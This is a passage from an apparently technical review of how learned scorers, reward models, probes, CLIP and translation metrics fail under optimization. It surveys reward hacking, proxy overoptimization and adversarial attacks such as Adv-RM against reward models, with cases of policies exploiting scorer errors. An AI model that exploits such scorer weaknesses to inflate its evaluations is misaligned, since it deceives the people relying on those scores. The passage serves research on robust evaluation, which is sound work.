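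Light tails are much less reassuring when error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exactly right about unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but makes normally distributed errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all the very high scores belong to mediocre outputs, because large errors on them are far more common than excellent outputs. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold for selection rises. It should approach 1, the top of the mediocre range, because better outputs need slightly less error to pass the threshold. With either limit, average quality stops rising while the score continues to increase.

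Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw reward models fail under optimization even though the tails of open reward models look light. It also causes the failure in the example of the rare exploits. Even if all the scores there lay between 0 and 1, which would rule out a heavy tail, best-of-10,000 would still usually pick an exploit, because the largest errors are all on bad outputs.

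A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so bounding the reward is the obvious precaution. This suits a probe trained on yes-or-no labels, but it is less suitable where extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

### Low average error and large regret

Accuracy limits the damage from optimization in one sense, since a scorer with no errors on base outputs leaves nothing to exploit among them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damage a small error allows. It measures a scorer by its mean squared error on base outputs, $e^2$, and a selection method by its regret, which is how far the average true quality of its choices falls below that of a better comparison policy.

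The bound also depends on a quantity called coverage, $C$. For each output of the better policy, one calculates how many times more probable it is than under the base distribution, and then averages. If the better policy produces only the best 1 in 10,000 outputs, $C$ is 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,e^2}.$$

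A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose two rare groups of outputs each make up 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution. One group has a true quality of 1 and the other 0, but the probe scores both 0.5. Everything else has a quality of 0.4, and the probe scores it correctly. The mean squared error is only 0.00005. But because both groups get the same score, a method that relies on the probe can do no better than guess which one is good. However it guesses, either group could be the good one, and in at least one of those two cases the method falls at least 0.5 short of a policy that produces only the good group.

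These are worst cases, and Huang and colleagues note that squared error may not be the tightest measure. They show that best-of-n can be as good as any method when the better policy doesn't raise any output's probability too much and n is well chosen. Past a certain n, best-of-n must get worse in some cases. They propose an alternative that penalizes outputs for being too improbable under the base distribution, and prove that this method doesn't get worse as n grows.

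In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) give a result that uses an accuracy measure closer to AUC. They object to squared error because doubling every score changes it without changing which output wins. They instead use pairwise error, the chance that the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two base outputs is better, with ties counting half. They judge the policy by its win rate, how often its output is better than a random base output.

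The results are more favorable when policies are judged by win rate. If the pairwise error is low, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that any method can guarantee. But low pairwise error does not guarantee high average quality, because win rate ignores the size of a loss. A policy that gives slightly better answers 99% of the time and disastrous ones 1% of the time wins 99% of its comparisons. A large n still leads to exploits, so Sriraman and Block also add a penalty for improbable outputs.

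### How much a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. They call a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if it has correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if fully optimizing it gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

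One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. With ordinary human driving, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. When they trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the entrances to the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, and the cars on the ramps never moved.

Held-out accuracy enters their main theorem directly, as the correlation. Let $\Delta s$ be the rise in the average score and $\Delta q$ the rise in average true quality, both in standard deviations of the base distribution. For single outputs such as texts or images, the theorem is

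$$\Delta q\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\Delta s-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the coverage of the optimized policy minus 1. The bound follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to true quality and an error that is uncorrelated with quality on base outputs. The error accounts for a fraction $1-r^2$ of the score's variance. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of that quantity's standard deviations. The error can therefore contribute at most the square-root term to the rise in score, and the rest comes from quality.

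Suppose a policy produces only the top-scoring 10% of base outputs. Then $\chi^2$ is 9, and if the scores are normally distributed, the average rises by 1.75 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.50. If the errors were independent and normal, quality would rise by 1.58. The guarantee is much weaker because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, and it soon disappears as selection becomes stricter:

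| Share of outputs kept | Rise in average score | $\chi^2$ | Correlation needed to rule out a fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 999 | 0.994 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 9,999 | 0.9992 |

The correlation of 0.79 between BERT's moral direction and crowdworkers' answers would fall just short of even the first row's requirement, and it was measured on a hand-picked list of questions, not on a policy's outputs. Any probe of human judgment is unlikely to meet the requirements in the last two rows, if only because people don't agree with each other that closely. A probe may well survive that much selection, but its correlation on base outputs isn't a reason to expect that it will.

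Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL. For an output that has become 1,000 times more probable, KL counts the logarithm of the ratio, about 7, while chi-squared counts the full 1,000. When they trained a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for people, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. The base policy had 16.37, and a policy trained without any penalty fell to 9.16. In this experiment, having a penalty mattered much more than which of the two it was. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against all the proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, not just the given one.

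### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit directly how much more probable any output can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, which ranks the base outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Since it only discards outputs and rescales the rest, no output becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as before. The average harm of any kind, even one nobody has thought of, is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it was under the base distribution. If exploits make up 1 in 10,000 base outputs, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% produces them at most once in 1,000 outputs, and one that picks from the top 1% at most once in 100.

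Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because n draws can make an output at most n times as probable. But it raises the expected score less. The best of 10 normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a random pick from the top 10%. Taylor proved that no method under the same cap has a higher expected score than a random pick from the top 1/n.

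A KL penalty gives no such cap if the reward is unbounded. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the formula for the penalized policy implies that no output becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as before, which is 7.4 times for $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 times for $\beta=0.1$. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that methods that choose a single output to maximize the score minus a penalty tend to settle on one fixed action, which could do any amount of hidden harm. Following a probe's gradient to a single best image would be an example.

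The quantilizer guarantee assumes that the base distribution is acceptable and that the score errs mostly by overrating outputs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when these assumptions don't hold. If the score can overrate an output only by a limited amount but can underrate it without limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or sampling from the unchanged base distribution. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only the base distribution has any guarantee. A quantilizer discards most ordinary outputs, and some of these might have had large benefits that the score missed and that offset harm from other outputs.

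Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. They did better than full optimization in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation of human play in only one. The theorem limits harm but doesn't guarantee any gain, and in the pinball game, the only one it applied to, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

### From theory to measurement

A cap on optimization limits each output to at most $K$ times its probability under the base distribution. If exploits make up a share $\varepsilon$ of that distribution, they make up at most $K\varepsilon$ of what the policy produces. The probe should therefore hold up while $K\varepsilon$ is small, even if its errors are heavy-tailed, but $\varepsilon$ is unknown. Without a cap, the theory gives grounds for optimism only if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, and independence is harder to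 believe.

Ordinary held-out data can put an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. If people check 2,000 random outputs and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. For best-of-16, this keeps exploits below 2.4% of the winners, which may be good enough. For best-of-1,000, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

A better use of the same effort is to label the outputs that a search would select. The average true quality under best-of-n is

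$$Q(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the average true quality of base outputs whose scores are at percentile $u$. With 1,000 samples, 63% of the winners come from the top 0.1% of scores, so nearly everything depends on quality in that narrow band. In the example of the rare exploits, one could sample 100,000 outputs, score them all, and have people judge the 100 with the highest scores. About ten of those would be exploits. Judging 2,000 outputs at random takes twenty times the work and would usually find none.

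*Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this approach, comparing the rank of each score with true utility within a fixed pool of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy harder must eventually lower the true reward, and offers a method for choosing how hard to optimize.

Sampling, though, can only find exploits that the base policy produces at a reasonable rate, while reinforcement learning and gradient methods can find much rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The Llama model would produce the best sequence they found with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so sampling would never find it. A policy that produced it just 1% of the time would therefore have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model, but its average reward would rise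 by less than 0.03. A KL penalty would easily prevent that. It offers no protection when someone optimizes the input directly, because that search isn't penalized for choosing improbable sequences.

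## Tests that search for inputs the scorer gets wrong

Much of what researchers know about deliberately searching for a scorer's errors comes from image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s by their pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction made a wrong answer more likely, it misclassified 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily because nearly every pixel in the originals is either black or white.

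### Why a linear score is easy to move

Suppose each coordinate of a feature vector $h$ can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The change that raises the score $w\cdot h$ the most adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The score then rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average size of a weight. So with enough coordinates, changes that are tiny in each one can add up to a large change in the score.

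Suppose a probe uses 1,536 features, the size of the ada-002 embeddings. For simplicity, suppose also that the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. The scores then have a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{1536}$, or 1.96. Changing each feature by 0.1 can raise the score by $0.1\times0.05\times1536$, or 7.7, which is nearly four standard deviations. A scenario with a logit of −3, or a 5% predicted chance of being pleasant, would move to 4.7, or 99%. With only 16 features, the same change to each would move the score by just 0.4 standard deviations.

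Random changes mostly cancel out. If each feature moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically move by about 0.2, so a probe can look very stable on noisy inputs and still be easy to push in its worst direction. The decision boundary is also close. Moving from a logit of −3 to 0 takes a step of length 1.5, while a typical feature vector here has length 39. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a similar result for one simple high-dimensional dataset. For any model on that dataset, the error rate alone limits how far the average input can be from the nearest error.

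This arithmetic is exact for the probe but not for the frozen network underneath it. Someone who wants to raise a score has to change the text or image, and there may be no input that produces the ideal change in the features. Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this, finding more non-linear behaviour along the direction of attack than along random directions. So we need experiments to measure how far a small change in the input can move a probe's score.

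The linear form also limits how we can fix the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model can't keep its score constant around each training example and still give different examples different scores. Retraining a probe can shift weight away from fragile features, but if all the useful features are fragile, only changing the network that produces them will help.

### Accuracy that rests on features people can't see

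It would be natural to expect a more accurate scorer to have fewer of these weaknesses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt this. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $f$ be a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. They call the feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

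$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so it gives weight to both kinds.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much non-robust features can contribute by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each one. They altered each photograph almost invisibly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, and used that class as its label. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labelled "ship". A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training data and 10% for guessing.

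In a second version, all the pictures in a given class got the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from their visible content would lower its test score. The network still scored 43.7%.

If a pretrained network has features like these and they correlate with people's verdicts, a probe will use them, and they will raise its held-out accuracy. An optimizer could then reverse that part of the signal without changing anything a person would notice. However, Ilyas and colleagues studied labels for objects, and the proportions may be different for pleasantness or approval.

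Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and questions whether it can. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights.

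A second scorer would be a poor check on errors that come from non-robust features, because separately trained models tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. But a second scorer would probably catch a bug that exists in only one set of weights.

### Worst-case tests on images

CLIP scores are close to linear probes. CLIP measures how well a picture fits a caption by taking the cosine between their embeddings. For a fixed caption, this is a weighted sum of the picture's normalized, frozen features, with the caption's embedding as the weights. In LAION's aesthetic predictor, the weights come from human ratings instead.

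These scores are easy to raise. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range was enough to make standard CLIP score noise and otherwise unedited photographs above the output of Imagic, a strong image editor. A version of CLIP trained with a different objective still ranked Imagic's output highest under the same attack. *FoCLIP* (2025) raised CLIP scores by 27.3% on average while keeping the pictures looking good. Converting these pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate. An attacker who knew about the detector might be able to avoid it.

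The result of a search depends on its restrictions as well as on the scorer. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), an unrestricted search for an image that CLIP would match to "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" produced something that looked like noise. A search that started from a painting of Isaac Newton and had to raise the score for "Albert Einstein" at many resolutions at once mostly changed the facial features. So CLIP has usable information about what Einstein looks like, but an unrestricted search can raise the score without using it.

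Image-quality models are closer to evaluative judgment, since their makers generally train them to predict the average rating people give a picture. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) reviews attacks on these models, including one from 2022 that uses a single pattern of faint noise to raise a picture's score whatever its content. Later attacks fit the noise to each picture, which works better and is harder to see. Keeping a model's weights secret may not be enough to protect it, because *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack that transfers to models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

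A low error rate under attack may just mean the attack was weak. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) defends a system that spots defective products using frozen image features. An attack tailored to the defence lowered the system's AUROC by 5 to 10 points more than a standard attack did.

### Rewording and matched pairs

Researchers usually test text scorers by rewording the input, because text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The changes, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around both answers, shouldn't affect which answer is better. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, in many cases falling below chance. Seven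 of the models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

A benchmark can hide such a weakness, as RewardBench's mathematics questions do. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues found that swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the original accuracy therefore came from the layout, and testing more pairs with the same layout would not have revealed this. They designed all their changes by hand, without looking at any particular model, and they expect that changes aimed at one model would lower accuracy further.

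They also tried to fix this by training a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Questions | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
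| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points on the original pairs and raised it by 3 to 4 points on the altered ones, except on safety questions, where accuracy fell on both. Wu and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the choices of the model trained with the penalty to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases, even though the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on the original benchmark.

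Vision-language models that judge what a robot has done show a similar split between accuracy and stability. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the instruction but leaves the robot's actions unchanged. GPT-5.1's contradiction rate was 15.3% when only words changed, 20.4% when the sentence structure changed, and 30.0% when the instruction switched between describing an action and describing its goal. A 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to give rewards had a contradiction rate of 3.4% when only words changed.

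Matched pairs of answers test for one bias at a time. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that compares a reward model's scores for answers that differ in length, confidence, formatting, flattery or repetition. The software also breaks the score down into contributions from each part of the network, which is possible because a reward model's last step is linear. But in two widely used reward models, these contributions didn't predict what happened when Nadaf swapped a part's activity between a good answer and a bad one (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). Inspecting the weights therefore can't replace changing the input and measuring how the score changes.

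Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rewrote answers in five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose. They looked for cases where a reward model preferred the rewritten answer but a larger reference model preferred the original, and found none. When they used synonyms instead of new styles, they found such cases for 19% of test prompts. But the reference model had also provided the reward model's training labels, so this test would miss any bias the two shared.

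### What robust training gains and costs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, and generates new ones as the model changes. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut a digit classifier's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training on random noise of the same size left the error under attack between 86% and 90%.

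Making a model robust often makes it less accurate, because non-robust features carry real information that the robust model ignores. The most efficient way to make probes robust would be to make the pretrained network robust once, so that every probe benefits. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can work for a simplified transformer, which stays robust on new tasks without more adversarial training. But the model can be less accurate on ordinary inputs even with unlimited data, and it needs more examples of each new task.

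In practice, a scorer can be made robust with little loss of accuracy. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) makes CLIP robust and then trains it further on people's judgments of which images look most alike. The resulting model is competitive with DreamSim, a leading model for this task, and also resists adversarial attacks. This is encouraging for probes, although similarity is a simpler judgment than approval.

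Adversarial training also changes what kind of errors remain. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. Online workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose the animal it showed. If spread evenly over the picture, even the largest changes would alter each colour value by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

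Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed with a robust network made people stop choosing the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes aimed to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People still needed changes about twice as large as the robust networks did for the same effect.

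So robust training removed much of the sensitivity that people don't share. If the same holds for evaluative judgments, optimizing against a robust scorer would tend to change things that people notice, but it might not make the output better. Small changes found using a network can alter what people report seeing, and they might alter people's ratings just as easily. In that case, asking people to rate the optimized outputs would not reliably reveal that the outputs hadn't improved.

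For text, Bukharin and colleagues built a search called Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model rates above average and a second rates poorly. They tried it on three of the best reward models of the time and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. People disagreed with the attacked model in 79 to 100% of the pairs. One model overrated answers that merely repeated the question, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others, so these errors seem to be mostly specific to each model.

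Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model without new human labels. They added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer labelled as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, their search stopped finding failures. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs are too similar. Because the search looks for disagreement between two reward models, it can't find errors that both make.

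### Whether training would find the same inputs

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that making the scorer robust is the wrong goal, calling it "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He is 95% confident that any objective for a real-world task will have adversarial inputs that have nothing to do with what its designers wanted to measure. An agent that cares only about getting a high evaluation has an incentive to look for those inputs.

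Turner would rather build agents that care about the outcome itself. Someone planning an evening may pick the plan that feels most promising, but they want to have fun, not to find the plan that produces the strongest feeling of promise. In his view, reward is a tool for shaping what a network learns, and the network need not end up pursuing reward. If so, even terrible errors in a scorer could be harmless, as long as the policy's outputs during training never trigger them.

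One objection is that the scorer's errors can end up in the agent's values. Suppose trainers want an agent to value diamonds, but the scorer sometimes rewards pictures of diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures, and will then pursue them without needing to fool anybody. Turner holds that an agent's values can be imperfect and still lead to good behaviour. This seems right for small differences in emphasis, but not for valuing the wrong object. Critics also object to the standard he sets for scorers, arguing that a scorer only has to be right about inputs that the agent it is training could find, rather than every possible input.

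His argument also doesn't help with best-of-n. Nothing in that process learns to value anything, so the scorer's errors feed straight into the choice.

A comparison by Bukharin and colleagues gives some idea of how often a policy reaches such inputs through ordinary reinforcement learning. To encourage overoptimization, they trained a policy on a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In their main test, which again used a larger reward model as the reference, the policy's answers exposed errors in the scorer for about 8% of prompts, compared with at least 99% for Adv-RM. Many of the overoptimized answers were still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting. When people judged answers from policies trained on the three leading reward models, the figures were 18 to 24% for ordinary training and 79 to 100% for Adv-RM.

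Ordinary training therefore finds far fewer failures than a deliberate search, at least in these runs of 150 to 240 steps. But it probably finds some of the same kinds of failures as Adv-RM, because repairing those let policies improve for two to three times as long.

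## Optimizing automatic judges of translations and images

Machine translation is one of the few fields where researchers have optimized a learned scorer and then had people rate the results. For years the standard automatic measure was BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation, so a good translation scores low if its wording differs from the reference. Newer metrics predict how a person would rate the translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that these metrics agree with human ratings more consistently than word matching does.

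These metrics are fine-tuned versions of pretrained encoders. BLEURT starts from BERT, COMET from the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, and Google's MetricX from another multilingual model. Fine-tuning changes the features of these models, so the metrics are closer to reward models than to probes.

### Choosing among 128 translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each source text in 14 language directions, then used a metric to pick one. If the metric doesn't need a reference translation, picking the translation with the highest score is ordinary best-of-n. MetricX does need a reference, and a text that hasn't been translated yet doesn't have one.

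Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by using the samples themselves as references. It scores each sample against all of them and outputs the one with the best average score, which is the sample the metric rates as most similar to the rest.

When Kovacs and colleagues selected translations this way with MetricX, the average MetricX error was 0.66, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. Scores on other learned metrics also improved. For example, the score on XCOMET-XXL, a large relative of COMET, rose from 82.3 to 85.5. But the score on a sentence-level version of BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1, so the automatic measures gave conflicting results about whether the translations had become better or worse.

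Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language directions, with the same rater judging every version of a passage. No single metric gave a general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX from Chinese to English, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored them significantly better.

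Selection tended to make translations more fluent and less accurate. In Chinese user reviews, for example, selecting with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In another Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. In the translation that MetricX scored highest, the seller says the item isn't in stock.

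Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the method compares samples only with each other, not with the source text. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, they raise one another's scores.

A search over 128 samples is fairly mild optimization. It can make a translation at most 128 times as probable, so a kind of mistake that appears in a tenth of the selected translations must appear in at least 1 in 1,280 of Gemini's samples. These failures therefore don't depend on very rare exploits. Selecting translations with a metric can fail to improve on greedy decoding simply because it replaces one common kind of error with another.

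Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this was because older systems wrote less fluently, so the gain in fluency from selection outweighed the loss in accuracy. Gemini's greedy translations were already so good that raters scored them above the human reference translations in all six directions. If this explanation is right, the same metric can improve a weak system's translations without improving a strong system's.

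Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. They had each metric rank the 128 samples and picked the sample with the best average rank. The best combination used both learned metrics and measures of word overlap. Raters scored its choices significantly better than those of greedy decoding overall, and better than those of every other method in five of the six directions. In the example of the seller, two of the learned metrics gave the wrong version a high score and two others gave it a low one, so averaging the ranks avoided the mistake.

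They also compared the metrics' rankings of translations with human ratings, using Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated orders and 1 for identical ones. Under minimum Bayes risk scoring, MetricX reached 0.29 for Chinese to English and 0.09 for English to German. An average of three other metrics reached 0.35 and 0.14. Kovacs and colleagues warn that the sample is biased because most of the rated translations had come through a selection process. That makes it the relevant sample for judging a scorer under optimization, but without a matching figure for unselected translations, we can't tell how much selection reduced accuracy. Each translation also had only one rater, which adds noise and would lower the correlations.

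### Checking one metric with another

Developers often select outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another, hoping the second will reveal errors in the first. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examine when this fails. They call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to develop a system and to evaluate it.

The clearest case comes from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems. An entry based on the Tower-v2 model used the metric COMET to select its translations. It came first in all 11 language directions in the organizers' automatic ranking, which combined two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. It did not come first in all of them in the human ranking; from English to Chinese, for example, people rated GPT-4 highest.

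To see how such a gap arises, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2. They either switched to the 70-billion-parameter version or kept the small model and used COMET to pick from 20 samples. They measured both changes with COMET and with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters.

COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of English-to-Chinese translations with the larger model, but for about 63% with selection. With selection, about a third of the translations gained on COMET while losing on chrF. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. When comparing ordinary systems, people prefer the one with a lead of that size about 95% of the time. Selection distorted the relationship between COMET and human scores in a similar way.

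Selecting translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET itself. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' similar training data and architectures. The two metrics share some errors, so translations that exploit one tend to exploit the other.

The same overlap shows up when metrics rank whole systems. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely a metric's confidence that one system beats another matched the confidence supported by human ratings, with 1 for a perfect match. For pairs that included the Tower-v2 entry, COMET scored 0.828 and MetricX 0.822. When the other system was among the strongest, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores fell to 0.678 and 0.652. MetricX did no better than COMET, even though it was not used to select the translations.

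Their remedy is to predict the score COMET would have given a translation if nobody had optimized for it. They train a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations from systems that didn't use COMET to choose their translations, then apply it to the entry that did. With the standard set of metrics, the figure for strong competitors rose only from 0.678 to 0.685. The best variant reached 0.866 across all competitors, compared with 0.828 for unadjusted COMET. The correction is useful, but it relies on metrics that may share COMET's errors.

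Filtering training data did much less damage. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random raised COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2.

### Training a translator on its metric

Yan and colleagues trained translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. They first trained each system on human translations. Then, for each source sentence, they had it generate 12 candidates, scored these against the reference, and adjusted the weights to raise the expected score. They repeated this with several metrics. The table gives the changes in score for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

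| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −4% |

With BLEURT as the reward, the system learned to translate almost anything into a garbled German hotel review. The two most common outputs, which differ only in one capital letter, praise the hotel's location and helpful staff and make up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scores this review 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a", on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

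No rater would call a hotel review a good translation of "123", so the metric clearly fails to match human judgment here. Yan and colleagues trace the error to training data. The translation corpus contains many hotel reviews, so the system easily produces such sentences. BLEURT's training data includes much synthetic text derived from similar corpora, and they suspect this is why BLEURT doesn't penalize the review.

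Training on BARTScore, which rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, produced another universal answer. When translating German to English, the system often repeated "Mallorca!"

COMET held up much better under optimization. BLEU fell by 15%, but this could simply mean that the system chose different words from the reference. UniTE's scores rose by about 10%, which is weak evidence of improvement because UniTE starts from the same pretrained encoder as COMET, and Yan and colleagues find that metrics with a common encoder tend to move together. BLEURT rose by 1.7%, which is better evidence because it starts from a different encoder. People did not rate these translations, so we know that COMET avoided an obvious collapse but not that the translations improved.

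Whether a metric survives optimization can also depend on the system it is used to train. When the target language was English, optimizing BLEURT didn't cause a collapse, and COMET and UniTE rose along with it. The collapses occurred in translation out of English, so a single test of BLEURT on translation into English would have missed them.

Yan and colleagues made training more stable by combining metrics and by also continuing to train on the reference translations. This continued training directly penalizes a system that stops translating, because producing a hotel review doesn't raise the probability it assigns to the reference translation.

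### The LAION predictor as a reward

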